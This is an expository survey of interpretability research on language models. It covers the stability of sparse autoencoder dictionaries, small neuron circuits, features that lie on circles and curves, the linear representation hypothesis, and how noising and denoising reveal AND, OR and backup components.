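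A large part of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns seems to depend on the training run. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's entries had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these entries had accurate descriptions, so being interpretable doesn't show that an entry is one of the network's own units. SAEs with the original sparsity penalty agreed more between runs than top-k SAEs did.

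Some disagreement may come from too little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching entries rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so an SAE can reconstruct well before its directions are stable.

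Ghosh and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable entries contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur between runs. Two SAEs might therefore learn the same plane but different axes within it. This could happen if a feature had several dimensions, in which case the plane would be a better candidate for the network's own unit than any single entry.

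### Reconstruction error and random baselines

An SAE also leaves part of the activation vector unexplained. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, increasing the number of entries from 768 to 98,304 reduced the reconstruction error by 58%, from 2.72 to 1.14. The last doubling reduced it by only 6%. Replacing the real activations with the largest SAE's reconstructions preserved 98% of the predictive performance that the model loses when the layer is set to zero. But zeroing a whole layer of the residual stream ruins the model, so even 2% of that loss could matter.

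An SAE can also reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and about 20 features present at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of entries and the right average number of active entries. When all the features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all from among the most common features.

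The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE could do if it learned less. They froze the decoder directions at random values in one version and froze the encoder weights in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The soft-frozen SAEs explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs. A language model's descriptions of their entries were almost as accurate (0.88 against 0.90), and the soft-frozen SAEs did as well or better on a test in which researchers edit one fact about a city without changing others. But the restriction still lets directions change considerably. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37°, enough for a direction that starts at right angles to a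 feature to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it.

The fully frozen versions are a more informative comparison. With random decoder directions, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. But both scored 0.70 at one of the sparsity levels tested when measured on how well one entry can identify a concept. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance. Training does improve the directions, but scores on some of the usual benchmarks barely change.

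Average scores can also hide weaknesses in the entries that account for the largest share of an SAE's activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* examined hundreds of SAEs and found that these entries were less interpretable than others and more often near-duplicates. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active entries supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some they supplied over 30%.

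Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs with directions built from labels, using GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They computed the direction for "the recipient is Mary" by averaging the activation vectors over sentences where this was true and subtracting the average over all sentences. Some SAEs trained on the same kind of sentence were about as good as these directions for editing the model's answer, so researchers who lack labels can get useful directions from an SAE. But when labels are available, simpler supervised methods often do better, as Kantamneni and colleagues found for probing and Wu and colleagues found for steering in 2025.

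### Small circuits made of neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because they believed any circuit made of neurons would be too large to understand. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this belief on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder prompts put another noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each prompt had a counterpart whose subject differed in number. The team selected circuits using 300 such pairs for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 others.

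They measured performance, m, as the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one. To test a circuit C, they set every unit outside it to its average activation over the dataset and let the rest of the model run normally. They also did the reverse, averaging the units in C and leaving those outside it, C̄, intact. If M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with all the units averaged, then

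Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness(C) = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where each m is an average over the test prompts. Suppose the intact model scores 5 and the model with every unit averaged scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6 and the units outside it score 1.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

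Both measures are necessary because networks contain backups. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right verb, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful, but its completeness will be close to 1 because the neuron outside the circuit can still produce that verb.

Earlier circuit studies had usually compared SAEs with the coordinates of the MLP output. Arora and colleagues used the MLP activations instead, which made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the privileged basis of the activations. The difference is probably so large because a single active neuron adds a whole vector to the MLP output, which spreads its effect over thousands of coordinates.

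SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller until Arora and colleagues also changed how they chose the units. To rank units without ablating each one, researchers estimate each unit's effect from the gradient, the rate at which m changes with the unit's activation v. An estimate based on the gradient at one point can be wrong. Suppose m rises by 1 as v goes from 0 to 1, then levels off. If v is 0 on one prompt and 2 on the other, the gradient at 2 is zero, even though the change from 0 to 2 raised m by 1.

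Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient over n steps between the two values:

IG(v) = Δv · (1/n) Σ ∂m/∂v

where Δv is the difference between them. In the example, the average gradient is 0.5 and Δv is 2, so the estimate is 1, as it should be. In a deep network, however, the estimates can be noisy, and each of the ten steps that Arora and colleagues used took a separate backward pass through the model.

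RelP, short for relevance patching, takes only one pass. Jafari and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time. It computes gradients in a simplified copy of the model, in which certain quantities stay fixed at the values they have on the current prompt. These include the attention weights, the number by which each normalisation step divides, and the factor by which the MLP's nonlinear function scales its input. With these fixed, most of the network becomes linear, so there is no curve to average over:

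RelP(v) = Δv · ∂m_copy/∂v

The one remaining nonlinear step is in Llama's MLPs, which multiply two weighted sums of the same input, p and q. Multiplying each sum by its gradient gives pq both times, so RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the product twice. Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to choose the units, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and SAEs closed. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and a neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice toward the 200. MLP activations also outperformed MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models and when the researchers selected units without paired prompts. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark found SAE features no better than neurons at locating an algorithm's variables.

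This result undermines the argument that SAEs are necessary for small circuits, but it doesn't directly compare neurons with directions, because the neurons came from the MLP activations, while the SAEs were trained on the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream. An SAE trained on the MLP activations might give even smaller circuits.

The count of 200 also depends on what the ablation leaves in place. Averaging over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, and the attention heads still run. The circuit therefore contains the neurons that distinguish singular from plural subjects, not all the neurons the model needs to write a sentence. The connections between neurons are less sparse. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

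A circuit can be small even if its neurons don't each carry one feature. Two hundred neurons is a lot for a single yes-or-no distinction, although some represent the number of the noun and others the form of the verb. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, much as a neuron dedicated to plurals would. But a neuron in layer 19 has negative activations on English plural subjects and positive ones on what seem to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. It mixes number with language and vocabulary, so later layers may need other neurons to interpret its signal. Faithfulness would be just as high if the circuit used a joint code spread over these 200 neurons.

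### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then tested a task with an intermediate step. They asked the chat version of the same model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model presumably has to work out that the state is Texas. Anthropic researchers had traced these steps in another model using cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but are trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs.

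Using RelP, the researchers found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They chose 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those in the Anthropic study.

To test a group, the researchers multiplied the activations of all its neurons by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", five of the six, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but of other states.

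This is evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of Texas, and that researchers can find this representation without training a dictionary. It is weaker evidence about what individual neurons represent. The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions fitted the task, and left most of the circuit unexplained. They changed each group as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing a single neuron would have been enough. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to group them. Their follow-up, *ADAG*, automates much of this work.

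One neuron did have a large effect by itself. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 belonged to the "say a capital" group, and its description concerned the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of the same form. For most of the questions, they could make the model answer with the state ("Texas") instead of the capital ("Austin").

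The neuron therefore helps determine whether the model names the capital or stops at the state. The result does not show where the model stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, since the neuron had a similar effect for many states. It also does not show that the neuron has only one meaning. All 50 questions asked for a state capital, so any unrelated features the neuron carries would have had little chance to appear.

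## Features that need more than one direction

Sparse autoencoders look for single directions, but some features do not fit on one. The day of the week is an example. Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, so a straight line cannot keep the days in order and also put the last one next to the first. A circle can. If Monday is day 0, day d has the coordinates

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

| Day | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
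|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. The sine separates these pairs, but the sines of Tuesday and Wednesday differ by only 0.19, so a little noise would confuse them. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday also has the same sine as Thursday. Identifying the day reliably requires the angle, which depends on both coordinates.

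The circle also simplifies arithmetic. Moving two days forward is a 103° rotation from any starting day. The new cosine depends on both the old cosine and the old sine, so a network that represented only one of them could not compute this rotation with fixed weights.

Each day still has its own direction. The projection onto Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday. A linear probe for "Tuesday" would score perfectly without revealing the circle. The circle also closely resembles the toy network's pentagon, in which five separate features shared two dimensions. Researchers therefore need a way to tell whether the circle is one two-dimensional feature or seven overlapping one-dimensional ones.

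### A test for features that cannot be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a statistical test for whether a feature is reducible. They treat a feature as a function that gives a list of numbers for every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of those numbers splits them into two parts, a and b, that are either statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or never active together. Otherwise, it is irreducible. Latitude and longitude might be independent, while separate directions for different dog breeds would never be active together.

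Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band:

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The maximum is over all directions v and shifts c, E denotes an average, and ε = 0.1 sets the band's width. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

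Two independent features have an S of zero. If two equally common features never occur together, half of the points lie on one axis, so M is at least 50%. For seven equally common days placed exactly as in the table, S is 1.95 bits, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other considerably, even at the best rotation. M is 29%, since no band of this width holds more than two of the seven days.

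### Circles in language models

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates. If an autoencoder used only two directions to represent a circle, most points would need both, so the sparsity penalty favours a larger set of similar directions spread around the circle. They therefore grouped dictionary entries with high cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and calculated both indices for the result. They had already spotted circles by eye in GPT-2 for days, months and years of the twentieth century. The combined score ranked these three 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. They found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

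Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use these circles. They asked 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 has a circle for days but got eight right, about as many as guessing would give. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, so the researchers intervened on those two. They fitted a circle to the activations at the token for the starting day, moved the point from one day to another, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the models' preference toward the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector did. In Mistral, they also tried other points in the plane and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

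The plane they found with the sparse autoencoder also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it gave the new answer an average lead of 2.01 in the model's output scores, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted to the task. When they reused both in layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect. The plane was therefore less specific to one layer than the circle.

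### Months added as numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by starting at August and turning six steps, as the circle might suggest.

The researchers first used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which subspace behaves like a given variable, to find subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month between prompts changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for this swap fell by about 80 percentage points, but swapping the answer worked. The MLP must therefore combine the two inputs, but probes could not reliably find a circle of months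 at that token until layers 22 to 25.

The researchers then copied the supposed sum from month questions into ordinary addition prompts. The model gave the predicted number, such as 14, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the copied sum was correct in 63% of interventions, so many of the errors must arise when the model converts the sum back to a month. Copying the sum from addition prompts into questions about months, weekdays and hours gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

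The sum itself lies on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 rather than 12. A circle of period 12 would put 2 and 14 at the same point, but the circle of period 5 puts 2 two-fifths of the way round and 14 four-fifths. Feucht and colleagues could also steer the calendar answers using circles fitted only to addition prompts, but they had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original, so these circles may not determine the answer alone.

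Within the layer's MLP, accuracy on addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, 0.2% of the total. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 belongs to one period. The neurons for a period each add a vector to the residual stream, and the sum of these vectors points to the right angle on that period's circle. The sum is therefore a joint state, even though few neurons produce it.

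This result weakens Engels and colleagues' conclusion that the circle of days is the basic unit of computation in such tasks. Their interventions changed the day at its own token, before the model had combined it with the number of days. The interventions therefore show that later steps get the day from the circle, but not that those steps rotate the circle. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and Mistral 7B might use a different method.

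### Position along a curve

Representing a quantity that does not repeat can also take several dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. Tokens vary in length, so the model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains.

The researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. A straight line would either put neighbouring counts too close together or make the vectors for high counts extremely long. Giving each count its own dimension would use more dimensions than necessary. A curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without needing extremely long vectors or 150 dimensions.

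When the researchers removed the six-dimensional subspace, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but not other tokens. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they replaced the average vector for that count with the average vector for another count. Making this replacement in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Attention heads later rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line's width, so that the two match when the line is nearly full.

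A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, which could easily have misled researchers into thinking that the model stores the count along one direction. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar position features in openly available models and notes that automatic descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting.

### Values stored by magnitude

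The circle and the curve each have a small subspace to themselves, but in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code whose features share directions. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. The smallest networks used the same directions for a token wherever it occurred and encoded its position in the size of its contribution to the state vector.

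A simplified case has three tokens, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each either +1 or −1, and a state with only one number:

h = x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/4

The sign of h gives x₁. Subtracting x₁ leaves a number whose sign gives x₂, and so on. But no single threshold on h can separate positive x₂ from negative x₂, because from the highest possible value of h to the lowest, x₂ is +, +, −, −, +, +, −, −. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

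The researchers tried three ways of changing a token in the stored sequence. The first two swapped the contents of learned subspaces. The first method used one subspace for each position, and the second used one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third method subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, scaling both vectors to suit the position. The table shows how often the network produced the intended sequence after each type of change.

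| Size of the state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Vectors scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the scaled vectors worked. They also worked in the larger networks, which have separate subspaces, so their success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers or more realistic tasks.

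### The linear representation hypothesis

Whether these results refute the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* popularised the term and described features as directions. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this description combined two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly. By linear behaviour, he meant that features combine by addition and become stronger by scaling.

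The circle of days contradicts only the first claim. A network can add a day's vector to the vectors for other features, and lengthening the day's vector represents the day more strongly without changing which day it is. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense. The onion code contradicts the second claim, because lengthening a token's vector moves the token to an earlier position. Olah considered the second claim much more important, since most existing methods could adapt to features with several dimensions but not to nonlinear features.

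In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The circles and onions are counterexamples to the strong version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a form of the strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models, although directions approximate many features well. The weak version is hard to refute because it allows for any number of curved features. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data.

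Others have broadened the hypothesis. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation vector as a sum of points, each from a different curved set, or manifold:

x = Σ f_i(m_i)

Here m_i is a position on manifold i, and f_i maps it into activation space. A feature with a single direction is the special case where the manifold is a ray, a line that starts at zero. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives a similar statement but calls it the "weak" hypothesis. Lee and colleagues use that word differently.

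Any set of activation vectors lies in some subspace, so the broader version is informative only if the subspaces are small and overlap little. The circles and the character count meet these conditions, but an onion code puts up to nine positions in the same subspace. The evidence so far is therefore strong against one-dimensional features as a general rule, but much weaker against small subspaces, at least in large language models.

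A circle in a small subspace could still be one feature or many. Olah suggested continuity as a criterion: if a model represents midnight at the end of Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a single feature. Engels and colleagues found this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did.

### One circle, many dictionary entries

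A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle of radius 1 with four entries whose directions are spaced at right angles. A point halfway between two neighbouring directions needs two active entries, with a total activation of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced directions, the total for a halfway point could fall to 1.08, and with 24 to 1.01. Dividing the circle more finely therefore lowers the sparsity penalty, even though the circle has not changed. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on a circle and found that adding entries kept reducing the loss until there were dozens.

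A dictionary can also split one feature into several entries in language models. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had ten entries for the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. This division was useful, because Gurnee and colleagues used the entries to find the curve that represents the count. But someone who counted entries would report ten features where the geometric description has one.

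Dividing common features can also leave fewer entries for rare ones. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n entries is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an autoencoder with N entries discovers grows only as

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, ten times as many entries find only about 6.8 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions. An autoencoder with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because the manifold took up nearly all the other entries.

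Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in practice, since it depends on the frequencies and shapes of real features, which are unknown. When they let the distance from the centre vary as well as the angle, the autoencoders soon stopped dividing the manifold. Real features may well vary this way, as the circles in GPT-2 do.

Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders often have some entries that cover small parts of a manifold and others that together span its subspace. This mix may explain why dictionaries differ between training runs and why steering with a single entry often works badly, since it can push the activation off the manifold. By contrast, when the researchers moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

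Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover whole manifolds by grouping entries according to how often they were active together. Entries that jointly span a subspace tend to be active on the same inputs, while entries that cover different parts of a curve tend not to be active together. An unusually high or unusually low rate of joint activity can therefore suggest that entries belong to the same manifold. The method recovered known manifolds and suggested new ones, but the researchers consider it unreliable because some entries respond to several unrelated things.

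## Causes that act only in combination

A network's output can depend on two or more components at once, and experimenters who change one component at a time can easily miss this. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, removing just one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that this is a problem for every method that intervenes on single parts of a network, because networks are highly redundant. As evidence, it notes that researchers can remove many of a trained network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance.

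### Corrupting a run and restoring it

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that the joint causes a researcher finds depend on the direction of the intervention. Their experiments pair a clean prompt with a corrupted one. The clean prompt can be a sentence like the one Makelov and colleagues used, in which John gives something to Mary. In the corrupted prompt, Alice is the giver, so the right name is no longer clear.

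In noising, the experimenter runs the clean prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the corrupted run, and checks whether the output changes. In denoising, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt, restores one activation to its clean value, and checks whether the output moves back towards the clean answer.

Chen and colleagues compare the two on a toy circuit with three kinds of gate:

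B₁ = A₁ AND A₂

B₂ = A₃ OR A₄

C = B₁ + B₂

Suppose all four A units are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. C is then 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows what happens to C when an experimenter changes one unit.

| Unit changed | C after noising (otherwise 2) | C after denoising (otherwise 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ or A₂ | 1 | 0 |
| A₃ or A₄ | 2 | 1 |
| B₁ or B₂ | 1 | 1 |

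Noising detects the connections, or edges, from A₁ and A₂ because an AND gate switches off when it loses either input. It misses the edges from A₃ and A₄ because either input alone keeps an OR gate on. Denoising detects the edges from A₃ and A₄ because restoring one input switches an OR gate back on, but it misses those from A₁ and A₂ because an AND gate needs both inputs. Both methods detect the edges from B₁ and B₂ to C. Researchers who run both methods can therefore label an edge as AND if only noising detects it, OR if only denoising does, and additive if both do.

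Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, and how they handle an OR gate depends on how they search. A greedy search tests edges in turn and permanently removes those that seem unimportant. If it tests A₃ first, it removes A₃, since A₄ keeps B₂ on. Removing A₄ would now switch B₂ off, so the search keeps A₄. If it had started with A₄, it would have kept A₃. A method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients leaves all the other edges in place, so it misses both A₃ and A₄.

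Chen and colleagues built simple versions of these gates in a one-layer transformer. Two attention heads each output 1 when on, and a nonlinear function receives their sum, x. The function ReLU(x − 1) makes an AND gate, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) makes an OR gate. In the clean run, both heads are on and x is 2. At that point the AND function has a slope of 1 and the OR function is flat, so a gradient measured there detects only the AND gate. Both gates depend only on a weighted sum, so a method that looks for directions could find either one.

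The labels depend on the pair of prompts as well as the network. If an AND gate is off in the clean run and on in the corrupted run, restoring one input is enough to restore the clean output, but corrupting one input is not enough to corrupt it, so the scheme labels the gate OR. The scheme also has no label for a unit that computes the exclusive-or of two inputs. If both inputs differ between the prompts, the unit's output is the same in both runs, so there is no contrast to explain. If only one input differs, noising and denoising both detect its effect, so its edge counts as additive.

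### Gates in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues applied the combined method to GPT-2 Small. To check the gate labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component, and the results matched the labels. For AND gates, removing a second edge did little further damage. For OR gates, removing a single edge hardly mattered. For additive gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one.

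They also looked at which components the gates connect in the task about Mary and John, where earlier research had worked out what many of the attention heads do. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. For example, induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, needed input from heads that detect repeated tokens and heads that attend to the previous token. OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, which suggests those heads are interchangeable. Additive gates often combined outputs from early and late layers.

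The proportions of AND, OR and additive gates depend on the search method. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the three types of edges. A gradient-based method found far fewer OR edges. A method that learns which edges to keep found mostly additive edges and few of the other two types. Chen and colleagues explain that this last method evaluates edges individually, which puts AND gates at a disadvantage. For example, if a gate with two inputs has an effect of 0.8, the method credits each edge with only 0.4. Additive gates contributed most to the output under all three methods.

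Even the equal split from greedy search may partly result from the procedure. Chen and colleagues aimed for noising and denoising circuits of equal size, because otherwise additive edges get the wrong label. But if two circuits have the same number of edges, the number found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising. There is therefore no reliable figure for how common joint causes are in GPT-2, let alone in larger models.

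The combined method found more complete circuits. When the researchers removed them from the model, performance fell further than when they removed noising-only circuits of the same size. The circuits also varied less between runs. With the method that learns which edges to keep, the average difference between two 1,000-edge circuits for the Mary and John task was about 90 edges smaller. However, the circuits performed the tasks no better by themselves, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since adopted the same gates and the same combination of interventions.

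These edges connect whole attention heads and MLP layers, so they don't show which neurons or directions inside them the gates use.

### Backup components

In the toy OR gate, both inputs are active when the network is intact, but some components become important only after others fail. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* calls this preemption, a term from the philosophy of causation for cases where one cause acts and so prevents another from acting.

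The best-known examples are in GPT-2 Small, where "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output in sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how much one backup head directly favoured the right name over the other. The head's direct contribution was 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 after the researchers removed the main name movers. A random comparison head stayed near zero. The backup head attended strongly to the right name even in the intact model.

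Denoising could easily miss this backup head. It restores the head's activation from the clean run, where the main heads are working and the backup contributes little. To detect the backup, researchers have to remove the main heads and then measure the backup's contribution again.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported and named similar compensation between whole layers in the language model Chinchilla 7B. But a network can seem to repair itself even if nothing takes over the lost function. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the first head takes away 3 points, but the later head also stops subtracting 1, so the score falls by only 2. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from this kind of opposition, which is already present in the intact model. In the name task, all seven heads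 that followed the relationship the paper predicted were opposing heads of this kind.

Both processes can occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup heads' contribution rose, while heads that had been suppressing the copied answer almost stopped doing so by the tenth removal. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not trigger the backup response, so the backup heads must react to some other effect of removing the retrieval heads completely.

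### A test based on splitting the group

Noising and denoising can show that several components matter, but they don't define when a group counts as a mechanism in its own right. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) proposes a stricter test, using a measure from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. A group of units in a particular state counts as a high-order mechanism only if every way of splitting the group makes its cause or its effect less probable.

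The test applies to systems that change state in discrete steps, as a neural network does from layer to layer. Let x be the state of a group of units at one step and y the state of some units at the next. To find the group's effect, the experimenter sets the group to x and calculates π(y|x), the probability of y averaged over all possible states of the other units, with each state weighted equally.

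A split ψ divides the group into parts and gives each part its own share of the units in y. A part can then influence only its own share. If π(y|x)_ψ is the probability of y after the split, the strength of the effect is

α_effect = min over ψ of log₂ [π(y|x) / π(y|x)_ψ]

The minimum selects the split that does the least damage. If even that split lowers the probability, α is positive and the group is irreducible. The strength of a cause has the same form, but the group is now the later one, y, and the formula compares how probable its state makes an earlier state x:

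α_cause = min over ψ of log₂ [π(x|y) / π(x|y)_ψ]

A single unit can't be divided, so for a single unit the only split cuts it off completely.

Suppose a unit D computes A AND B, and all three units are on. Only one of the four possible input states switches D on, so without any intervention its probability of being on is 1/4. Forcing A on raises this to 1/2, and forcing both inputs on raises it to 1. Splitting the pair, by assigning D to either A or B, lowers the probability to 1/2, so the pair's effect has a strength of log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. The strength of the pair as a cause is 2 bits, because D being on makes it certain that both inputs were on, which would otherwise have a probability of 1/4.

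The same calculation gives different results for an OR unit and an XNOR unit, which is on when its inputs are equal. Both inputs and the unit are on in every row.

| Unit | Effect of A alone | Effect of the pair | Cause of the unit being on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.415 bits | 0 | A or B, undetermined (0.415 bits) |
| AND | 1 bit | 1 bit | the pair (2 bits) |
| XNOR | 0 | 1 bit | the pair (1 bit) |

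Noising one input at a time can't distinguish the last two rows, because switching off either input alone turns off both an AND unit and an XNOR unit. The two units differ only when both inputs are off.

Albantakis and colleagues derive the test from several principles. Composition allows groups of any size to have their own causes and effects, in addition to those of their members. In the AND row, for example, A, B and the pair each have an effect. Integration requires α to be positive. The OR pair fails this requirement because either input alone guarantees the output. Exclusion allows each group only one cause and one effect, in each case the candidate with the highest α. If a smaller and a larger candidate tie, the smaller one is chosen. If a tie remains, as between the two inputs of the OR unit, the cause is undetermined.

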